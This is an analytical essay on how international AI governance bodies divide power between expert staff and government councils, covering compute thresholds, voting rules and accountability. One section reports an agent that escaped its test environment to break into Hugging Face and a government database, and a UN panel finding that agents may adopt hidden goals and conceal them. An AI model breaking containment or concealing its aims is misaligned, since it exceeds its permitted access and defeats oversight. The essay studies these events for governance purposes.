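# Expert Delegation and Political Control in International AI Governance Bodies

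## The parts of an international AI body and the bodies that exist

An international AI governance body is an organisation that states set up by agreement to make, check or enforce common rules for artificial intelligence. Like other international organisations, it must divide its work between expert staff, who understand the systems and can act quickly, and government representatives, who answer for the consequences. The agencies that monitor nuclear material and chemical weapons have had their own arrangements for this for decades. For AI, such arrangements were still mostly being designed in December 2026. Governments had signed the founding agreement of one new organisation, opened a forum for all members of the United Nations and agreed on an emergency channel, but none of these could inspect a laboratory or stop a company from training a model.

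Suppose a treaty bars anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up a training run. Such a limit, called a compute threshold, uses the amount of calculation as a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, the finished model will be. If a research group then publishes a method that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the calculation, a model that used to need 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 10²³, and the treaty no longer prevents anyone from training it. In general, if a new method makes training k times more efficient, a threshold T has to fall to T/k to keep the same models out of reach. Somebody must estimate k, which is hard because a method may help one kind of model and do little for another. Somebody must then order the change before laboratories exploit the gap.

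Who should set the new limit? Engineers could probably produce a usable estimate in days or weeks. But the new limit would also outlaw every planned run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, including harmless ones, and some of those runs would belong to companies that had paid for data centres relying on the old limit. Their governments would want a say. If governments decide, they may need months, and they may bargain over k as if it were a tariff. If the staff decide, unelected officials will have closed part of an industry in a country that may never have agreed to the new limit.

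### Three organs and a head

Bodies that verify arms agreements usually have three organs. The conference of the parties, usually the highest organ, is the meeting of all member states, generally held once a year. It is too large to supervise work from week to week, so a smaller group of governments, the executive council, does so between meetings. The technical secretariat, headed by the Director-General, is the permanent expert staff who inspect, measure and report.

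The two standard models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW follows the pattern closely. Its Conference has 193 members and elects an Executive Council of 41 for two-year terms. The Conference also appoints the Director-General, on the Council's recommendation, for at most two four-year terms.

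An organisation chart with three boxes reveals little about where power lies. At the IAEA, for example, the council is called the Board of Governors, has 35 members, and is stronger than the full conference. The Board decides whether a state has broken its obligations on nuclear material, and it appoints the Director General, subject to the conference's approval.

Both councils favour states with a stake in the technology. The outgoing IAEA Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology for some of the seats on the next Board, and the Chemical Weapons Convention reserves a share of the OPCW council's seats for the states with the most significant chemical industries in each region. An AI council on either pattern would almost certainly include the United States and China, if they joined, so the two governments with the most to lose from an inspection would help to supervise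 the inspectors.

### Delegation, oversight and the five powers

Delegation means that states give others the authority to decide or act on their behalf, and can limit or withdraw that authority. A state that joins an international body delegates twice, first to the organisation, where other governments may outvote it, and then, together with those governments, to the organisation's staff. Political oversight means governments' powers to approve, veto, review, fund or dismiss those to whom they have delegated.

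Five powers are at stake in the design of an AI body:

- Starting inspections. Routine visits on a schedule cause little trouble. The hard cases are the challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of one state at the request of another, and the special inspection, which the IAEA seeks when ordinary information is not enough. For AI, either could mean sending people into a data centre whose owner and government would rather keep them out.
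- Changing technical limits, such as the compute threshold in the example above.
- Declaring a breach. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. Part of it is a question of fact (did the run exceed the limit?), but it is also an accusation, with diplomatic costs for whoever makes it.
- Ordering a halt to a training run or to the work of a data centre. The older regimes offer less guidance here. Nuclear and chemical inspectors report what they find, and they cannot shut a plant themselves.
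- Appointing or dismissing the head. This power bears on all the others, because a Director-General who can lose the post over an unwelcome report has a reason to soften it. The OPCW's members dismissed their first Director-General, José Bustani, in 2002, about a year into his second term.

Governments can keep more or less of each power, depending on the voting rule. Under a green-light rule, an action goes ahead only if the council votes to approve it. Under a red-light rule, it goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. Suppose a council has 41 members and either vote needs a majority of all members. If 15 governments favour an inspection, 10 oppose it and 16 abstain, the inspection does not go ahead under the green-light rule, because approval needs 21 votes. It does go ahead under the red-light rule, because stopping it also needs 21 votes. The results differ because the 16 abstentions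 leave both sides without a majority.

### What governments had set up by December 2026

In the general debate of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Center saw states moving on three scales, through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal but young processes. Nothing that governments had created held any of the first four powers. Two draft agreements on superintelligence from 2025 assign inspection and enforcement powers, but they are only proposals.

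#### WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closest to the institutional form described above. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Most signatories are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. China is the only signatory that leads in building advanced models.

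WAICO has two organs, while the older bodies have three. In his article-by-article analysis of the agreement, Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, describes a Council of all the members that takes the decisions and a Secretariat that serves it. There is no smaller group of governments to oversee the staff from month to month. The Council elects a Chairperson at its annual plenary, but the agreement doesn't define that person's authority. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that the Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups. The Council could therefore add an executive committee or an expert panel later without amending the treaty.

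WAICO has at most the last of the five powers. Its functions, which cover only civilian AI, are to match supply and demand for AI among its members, build capacity, encourage open-source development, cooperate with other organisations, promote global governance alongside the UN, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of these involves entering a data centre, judging a member or stopping a training run. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day produce binding principles without a further treaty, which would bring it nearer to setting technical limits. But the functions he lists are for coordination, and a state can decline to take part. The Council is the obvious candidate to appoint WAICO's head because it is the only organ that makes decisions. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

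Governments also control the funding. The Council sets each member's contribution, based on the Universal Postal Union's classes, and must approve any money from companies, individuals or other outside donors. These donations may not distort the organisation's purposes, a condition that could be hard to apply if an AI company became a large donor. A member can leave on a year's notice, so it can easily revoke its delegation.

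Under the voting rule, relatively few governments could steer the organisation. A plenary needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members. The Council must first seek consensus, and only when every effort has failed can it decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With n members, the quorum is 2n/3, rounded up. If only a quorum attends and everyone present votes, the smallest winning vote is two-thirds of that quorum, again rounded up.

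| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at a bare quorum | Votes needed if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for an organisation of 29 and one vote for an organisation of three. These do not follow from the rule, since 13 is only 65 per cent of 20 and one is half of two. Abstentions could lower the number of votes needed. The UN General Assembly does not count abstaining members as voting, and if WAICO's Council adopts the same convention, one vote could carry a decision in an organisation of three if the only other member present abstained. Magliveras's underlying concern still holds, because two governments could decide everything in a very small WAICO.

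In a larger body, a little under half of the members can pass a decision when attendance is low. Blocking a decision is also easy. With 38 members, any 13 can stop a contested proposal by voting against it, and the same 13 can stop all business by staying away, because 25 states do not make a quorum. A Council that meets in plenary once a year and must exhaust the search for consensus before it votes would be poorly suited to lowering a compute threshold quickly, though nobody has asked it to do that.

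The Council also could not lawfully act yet when China ratified the agreement, because it needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, the text of which appears in Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on Establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first to ratify of the 38 founding members at the time, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

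#### The Global Dialogue and the Security Council

The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, includes more countries but has less power. The General Assembly set its terms in August 2025, along with those of a scientific panel to inform governments. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Roberto Viola of the European Commission noted in the European Union's statement to the *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that this was the first time all UN members had gathered for a meeting devoted to AI governance. The Dialogue has none of the five powers, and Magliveras thinks neither it nor the UN's other AI initiatives can lead to binding regulation.

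The Security Council is the one existing organ that might order a halt, because under the UN Charter it can impose binding measures in response to a threat to peace. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI spreads dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit. But the meeting was only a briefing, and each of the five permanent members can veto any measure. One of them, the United States, warned at the meeting against any drift toward global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two months later Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no authority to create a regulator himself, asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a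 year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

#### The US–China incident channel

The narrowest arrangement is between the two states that matter most, the United States and China. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They differ mainly in vocabulary, with the White House using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*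 (2026) reports that the summit also produced a promise of a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, and calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

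The channel has none of the five powers, and the two governments have no common staff to delegate them to. But the choice between expert and political control still arises within it. An engineer on duty could judge from technical evidence whether a model had escaped its test environment and warn the other side within the hour. A diplomat in the same job would probably need clearance first, and might be right to seek it, since a rival could also learn something from the warning about what the sender's laboratories are doing.

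#### The call for a new institution

The last item is a proposal from heads of government, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's presidential office posted on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published a version with 21 countries the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this call and the WAICO agreement. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Without the United States and China, an inspectorate would have few of the most advanced laboratories to inspect.

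The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI models pass certain levels of capability. The institution does not exist, but if states built it as described, it would have something like the power to set technical limits, provided its standards were binding. It would also have something close to the power to inspect, although a body can "enable" verification just by lending methods and instruments to national inspectors. The text does not mention declaring a breach, ordering a halt or choosing its head.

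The language about convening states leans toward political control, because governments would meet once a model crosses a threshold. But someone must first determine that the model has crossed it, and the leaders did not say whether the institution's staff or its members would do this.

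## The case for letting technical staff decide

People who favour technical authority want the secretariat to determine when a model has crossed a threshold, and some also want it to share in deciding what happens next. They argue from speed, expertise and credible commitment. The three arguments support giving the secretariat different amounts of power, and all draw partly on an idea from the 1940s.

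### Mitrany and functionalism

In 1943, when others were drafting constitutions for a world federation, the political scientist David Mitrany published a pamphlet called *A Working Peace System*. He thought states would never hand over all their sovereignty at once but might hand it over one task at a time. States with ships would join a shipping body, states with airlines would join an aviation body, and each body would have only the powers its task required. Specialists would do the work, and rivalry between states would matter less as daily life came to depend more on these bodies. Scholars call this approach functionalism.

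Functionalists had a wartime model in the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which coordinated the Allies' shipping in the First World War. Arthur Salter, a British official who worked with it, concluded that experts from different countries could settle such matters directly with one another. However, these experts kept their ties to their own ministries, so they were closer to a working group of national civil servants than to an independent secretariat. National AI testing institutes could cooperate in the same way without a new organisation.

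The Allies wanted the same thing, which limits how well their model applies to AI. Cooperation by task is easiest where everyone gains from a common standard and nobody gains much by cheating, as with international mail, but the United States and China both see AI as a source of military and economic strength. A functionalist could answer that governments need not hand over control of AI as a whole. They could start with one job, such as counting specialised chips or running a shared test, and extend the arrangement if it worked. That is reasonable as long as the count has no consequences, but governments will care a great deal about who does the counting once it determines who may train a model.

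### The argument from speed

The argument runs as follows:

1. AI capabilities, and the ways around any rule about them, can change within weeks.
2. A council of governments usually needs months to agree on a response.
3. Some of the harm that occurs in the meantime is irreversible.
4. Staff should therefore be able to act before the council has agreed.

There is good evidence for the first premise. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one capability score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. In the first half of 2026, new models set records on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April and 9 June, four to seven weeks apart. The June model's lead over the previous record was within the margin of error (162.5 against 161.7,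 give or take about three points), so the trend is better evidence than any single record. At 14 points a year, a council that took six months to respond would face models 7 points stronger than those it had started discussing. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released the following February.

Progress may have sped up since. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above what the earlier trend predicted. Epoch AI changed its scoring method that month (Barry, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026), so the difference between the June and November scores is not a reliable measure of the gain.

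Compute thresholds also become outdated. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, the efficiency gain k would reach 10^(t/2) after t years. To cover the same performance, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 5.6 × 10²³ after six months and 3.2 × 10²³ after a year.

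A steady trend, though, is the easiest kind of change to write into a treaty. Governments could agree once that the limit falls by 44 per cent every six months, and nobody would need to act quickly until progress departed from the trend. The need for speed is therefore an argument about unexpected developments, and there were several in 2026.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether they can break into simulated company networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. The institute then built harder networks. On 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded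 in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Even so, a council that met in April and not again until December would have missed the whole development.

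#### The July 2026 escape

The other surprise happened outside a simulation, while OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agent that pursued the benchmark so aggressively that it escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's scientific panel later described a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Center dates the breach to July, while Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) puts it between May and July. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

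The escape shows how little time there can be to respond, but it's weaker evidence for giving power to international staff. The people best placed to stop the agents were at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A secretariat could have helped only if it already had monitors inside the test environment, or had both a duty to receive alerts and the power to order other laboratories to stop similar tests. The international experts also weren't especially quick. The incident was public by 22 July, and the panel published its assessment on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. The panel was never meant to handle emergencies, so its timing is weak evidence of how fast a standing inspectorate would be. But it does suggest that expertise alone won't produce a quick response. Staff also need access to the systems, a duty officer and authority to act.

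The third premise, about irreversible harm, is strongest for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded by anyone. Bogaart and colleagues report that one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A council can forbid the release of such a model, but it cannot recall the copies once the weights are public.

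#### Fast but wrong

Acting quickly helps little if the action is wrong. Suppose that staff see signs of a dangerous training run. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that an immediate halt would prevent if the danger is real, and C the harm that the halt would cause if it isn't. Halting at once is better than waiting until it is too late if pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + H). If H is fifty times C, staff should act on a 2 per cent chance of danger. If H and C are equal, they should act only if the danger is more likely than not to be real.

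Defenders of quick action reply that C is usually small. Developers save their progress during training, so they can resume a run after a week's pause, losing little but time. This seems right for a single halt. But a secretariat would see many alarms, and if only one in a hundred were real, halting a run each time would be a mistake even if the harm were fifty times C. The formula also leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms, because governments that have seen ten may ignore the next. So the argument from speed supports letting staff take steps they can undo, such as sending inspectors or pausing a run for a few days. It gives little support to letting them accuse a state of a breach, since an accusation is hard to take back and seldom has to be made within a week.

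Governments could also gain speed by making the council smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that would begin with only the United States and China, on the reasoning that an agreement is most responsive when few parties have to consent to a change. Two governments can decide faster than forty-one, but they can also deadlock, and the United States and China would have more reason to do so than most.

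### The argument from expertise

This argument starts from what a technical limit is:

1. A limit on AI rests on a measurement, such as training compute or a test score, and not on danger itself.
2. How well the measurement tracks the danger is a technical question, and the answer changes as the technology does.
3. People who don't understand the measurement will set the limit in the wrong place or trade it for something else.
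4. The people who understand the measurement should therefore set the limit.

Scher and colleagues' draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered two well-known models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the limit to 10²⁵ would be a tenfold increase and would let both models through, but a diplomat who proposed it as a compromise might think of it as a small concession because only one digit in the exponent changes.

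Specialists are also more likely to notice when a measurement has stopped working. Once two models break into the UK institute's hardest network in every run, evaluators can no longer use that network to tell which model is stronger, and they have to build a harder one. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sees the same problem in AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to this work were also becoming harder to measure.

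That finding is a reason to want specialists but also a reason to trust their numbers less, because it means measurement is harder. Geo News reported that the pace of progress surprised the UK institute, even though it had designed the test and had been following these models all year. Still, the case for specialists requires only that they do better than governments, and a ministry without a testing team would presumably have been more surprised.

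A more serious objection is that setting a limit requires value judgments as well as knowledge. Suppose the staff could show that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP carry a one per cent chance of some disaster. Whether one per cent is acceptable depends on how much people value the models' benefits and on who would bear the harm, and engineers have no special authority on either question.

The UN panel's first brief drew a version of this complaint. The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts, but they serve in a personal capacity, and no UN body reviews or approves their findings. In the brief, the panel concluded that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that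 this treats a company's misconduct as a technical problem with technical solutions and sidelines ordinary corporate liability. They also criticize the panel's choice of case and its opacity. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity whom Stokel-Walker interviewed in July, had already rejected the word "rogue" because, he said, the agent did what it was asked to do and cheated to do it.

These critics are partly unfair to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and separates what the incident showed from what might happen later. But the dispute has practical consequences. If the main failure was poor containment, the remedy is fines and better-isolated test environments, but if it was the way developers train agents, the remedy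 may be to stop some kinds of training. An expert body with the power to order halts would be choosing between these remedies whenever it decided how to describe an incident.

The usual reply is to split the decision. Governments say how much risk they will accept, or which abilities no model may have, and the staff turn that into a numerical limit and keep it up to date. This works when the technical question has a fairly definite answer, but in AI it often doesn't have one. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit out of caution. If the evidence fits any limit from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP, whoever picks the number is also deciding how cautious the world should be. Expertise is a good reason to let staff estimate how much more efficient training has become, but a weaker reason to let them choose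 the first limit.

### The argument from credible commitment

The third argument would hold even if governments were quick and well informed, because it concerns their incentives:

1. A government gains from promising to enforce a strict limit, but when the time comes it often gains more from granting an exception.
2. Companies and other governments foresee the exception and plan for it, so the promise changes little.
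3. A body that gains nothing from the exception would enforce the limit, and others would expect it to.
4. Governments can therefore make their own promises believable by handing over the decision.

Economists developed this reasoning to explain independent central banks. A government promises low inflation so that firms and unions will set prices and wages accordingly. Once they have, the government could create a short boom before an election by making credit cheap. Firms and unions know this, so they build higher inflation into their contracts, and the country gets the inflation without the boom. Central bank governors who don't face the voters have less to gain from a boom. If firms and unions believe that the bank will keep inflation low, they seek smaller price and wage increases, and the bank can keep inflation low with less harm to the economy.

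The same thing can happen with a compute threshold. A company considering a data centre for a training run above the limit might gain $4 billion if its government granted an exemption and lose $10 billion if the government enforced the rule. If q is the chance of enforcement, the expected gain in billions of dollars is 4(1 − q) − 10q, which is positive whenever q is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent. A company that expects a 25 per cent chance of enforcement would therefore still build. Once the data centre exists, enforcement would hurt its workers and investors, so q falls further. An outside body without ties to the company could keep q high enough that the company never builds the data centre, and the body would not have to order a halt.

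Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied regulation in Europe, extended the case from central banks to regulators in general. He called them non-majoritarian institutions, meaning bodies that exercise public power without answering directly to voters or elected politicians. He asserted in the subtitle of *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996) that democracies need such institutions. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), he answered the complaint that they lack democratic legitimacy by arguing that they need a better structure of accountability, not less independence. For an AI secretariat, this could mean publishing its reasons, submitting to audits and facing an appeal body that can overturn its decisions but cannot dictate them in advance.

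The analogy with central banks is weakest on permanence. A central bank works under a national law that the government can change only in public and usually with some political damage. An international secretariat depends on members that can leave, as WAICO's can on a year's notice, or withhold their contributions. A state that wanted an exemption could threaten to do either. The commitment is then only about as strong as the harm the state would suffer by leaving, and a large country with its own chips and laboratories might not suffer much. Staff also have interests of their own, and may hope for a second term, a larger budget or a later job at an AI company.

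Defenders can reply that an imperfect commitment still helps. A government that has to leave an organisation publicly to exempt itself from a limit will do so less often than if it could grant itself exemptions quietly at home. Other governments would also learn that the limit no longer held, which matters a good deal when each side's restraint depends on the other's.

The European Commission, the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank built their authority partly on the claim that insulation from elections let them pursue long-term goals. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article on the European Union, contends that this claim looks outdated at a time of volatility and government by emergency. Both are common in AI policy, and they expose a tension in the case for technical staff. The argument from commitment depends on staff who stick to a rule under pressure, while the argument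 from speed depends on staff who can change it within days. Central banks do both by keeping the goal fixed, for example at 2 per cent inflation, and moving the interest rate as often as necessary. An AI body could do the same if governments agreed on a goal as clear as an inflation rate, but they have not yet agreed on how to measure danger.

### Who would delegate, and how much

Advocates of technical bodies for AI mostly propose less delegation than these arguments would justify. In 2023, Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities sketched two relevant institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would only build expert consensus, much as the UN panel now does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, modeled partly on the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its role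 would cover technical limits and perhaps inspections. Ho and colleagues also warned that standards might not keep up with AI, and that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want much more intrusive controls because they expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, but the council would govern the agreement, and the United States and China would also check compliance themselves. One of the two 2025 drafts also gives the Director-General a 30-day power to act first. Even people who think the danger is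 extreme would therefore give technical staff wide access but only limited power to decide.

The experts who briefed the Security Council in September 2026 did not ask it to step aside either. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2023 proposal who now co-chairs the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and described them as a threat facing the council. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and accountable governments had to shape them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

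## The case for keeping political councils in control

People who want governments to keep control can accept that AI changes quickly and that engineers measure it better than diplomats do. They deny that this entitles the engineers to decide. Their argument has four premises:

1. A limit on AI settles how much risk to accept and who pays for reducing it, and these are value judgements.
2. Officials who make such judgements for other people should answer to them, and people can reach international officials only through governments.
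3. Staff drift from their instructions unless governments supervise them.
4. Powerful states leave or ignore bodies that they cannot restrain.

If these arguments are right, governments should keep the final say over anything that matters a great deal to a member, such as an inspection or a halt. The premise about powerful states would hold even if the staff were perfectly wise and honest.

### Risk and who pays to reduce it

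Suppose the staff of an AI body find that a stricter compute threshold would cut the yearly chance of some disaster from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, but would cost the world $200 billion a year in lost benefits. The stricter threshold is worth having if the disaster would do more than $50 trillion of damage ($200 billion ÷ 0.004), a little under half of annual world output. Even if the staff have both figures right, they cannot say whether the disaster is that bad, because the answer depends on how much weight one gives to deaths, or to people not yet born. A poor country that hopes AI will bring it better medicine may reasonably choose differently from a rich one.

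Limits on AI training can also burden some countries more than others. If two or three countries already have models from training runs above the limit, a ban on new runs preserves their lead and stops everyone else from catching up. A rule that also made them switch off those models would put more of the burden on the leaders. Staff can estimate the effects of either rule, but choosing between them is a political decision. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a related complaint in the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he defended every country's right to use technology peacefully and warned against overstretching the idea of national security.

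The best objection is that governments routinely leave value judgements to experts. Drug regulators decide which side effects are acceptable for which benefit, and few people want a parliament to vote on each medicine. A council is also not a neutral judge of who should bear the burden. AI companies have easier access to ministers than the people who would suffer in a disaster do, and some of those people live in countries without a seat on the council.

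This is a good argument against having governments vote on every measurement, but a weaker one against having a council that sets the goals and can overrule the staff. A legislature can amend the law that a drug regulator works under, while only the council and the conference of the parties would have comparable power over an AI secretariat.

### The chain of accountability

A voter who is angry with a national regulator can complain to a member of parliament, who can question the minister. The minister can often replace the regulator's head or propose a new law. The route to an international inspector is longer. The voter's government instructs an ambassador, who sits on a council with perhaps forty others. The council supervises the Director-General, who manages the inspector. If the council cannot overrule or dismiss the Director-General, the voter has no way to hold the inspector to account.

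In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) divide accountability into a standard of conduct, information about whether officials have met it, and the ability to sanction them if they have not. Under Majone's approach, published reasons and audits could supply the information. Somebody must still be able to reverse a decision or remove the person who made it. If an appeal body has that power, the question of who appoints its members comes up again.

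In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl answered no, partly because citizens have little influence over foreign policy even inside democracies. This difficulty affects political councils as well. Many members of a worldwide AI body would not be democracies, and if each government had one vote, a country of one million people would count as much as a country of one billion.

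A majority vote among governments may settle little. In November 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Only 43 per cent of participating states voted in favour, even though the draft was about holding discussions. People whose governments voted against it have little reason to see the result as their own decision.

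Defenders of councils can argue that a council's accountability, though poor, is still greater than a secretariat's. At least some governments face voters, and all of them must deal with unemployment, angry companies or a disaster on their own territory, whereas a secretariat has no territory.

### How staff drift from their instructions

Political scientists analyse this problem with principal–agent theory, in which a principal (here, the council) gives an agent (the secretariat) authority to act on its behalf. Problems arise when the agent has different goals and knows things the principal does not. Darren Hawkins and colleagues applied the theory to international bodies in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006). They distinguish two problems. The first is shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, as when an AI inspector accepts a company's own computer logs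 because checking them is tedious. The second is slippage, where the agent moves policy towards its own preferences, as when evaluators set a limit lower than governments intended because they fear AI more than the governments do.

A council may do better to tolerate some staff bias than to decide alone. Suppose the best compute threshold for the council is 10ˣ FLOP. The council does not know x, and its guesses miss by a typical error σ. The staff know x but would choose x + b, where b is their bias. If the loss is the square of the error, the council's average loss is σ² when it decides alone and b² when it delegates, so it should delegate whenever the size of b is less than σ. If its own guesses typically miss by half a power of ten, its loss is 0.25. Delegating to staff with a bias of 0.3 would reduce the loss to 0.09, but a bias of 0.7 would raise it to 0.49. The council will often be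 unable to apply this rule, however, because it lacks the knowledge to measure b as well as x.

The model also assumes that the staff know the right answer. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore describe organisations that go wrong without anyone acting selfishly, because officials come to treat their rules and categories as the purpose of the work. In one of their cases, the Rwandan genocide of 1994, UN Secretariat officials had absorbed a view of peacekeeping that valued neutrality and consent, which made it harder for them to see the killing as something peacekeepers should stop. Staff at an AI secretariat who had spent ten years counting FLOP might similarly keep counting after FLOP had stopped being a good measure of danger.

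The main objection to using the theory as a case for political control is that governments drift from their original aims too. Hawkins and colleagues recognise that states sometimes delegate because they want an agent they cannot easily steer. If an election brings in a government that wants a looser limit, the new ministers will see a secretariat that keeps to the old limit as disobedient, even though it is doing what their predecessors wanted.

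A divided council may also be unable to correct its staff, even if it has the formal power to overrule them. Suppose that nine governments want thresholds of 10²², 10²²·⁵, 10²³ and so on up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and that overruling the staff takes six votes. The staff can then set any threshold from 10²³·⁵ to 10²⁴·⁵, a tenfold range, because fewer than six governments would want it higher and fewer than six would want it lower.

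### Why powerful states stay or leave

In 1984 the International Court of Justice agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against the United States over the mining of its harbours and American support for the Contra rebels. The United States stopped taking part the following January and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. After the court ruled against it in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The judges were about as independent as international officials can be, but this did not help them enforce the ruling.

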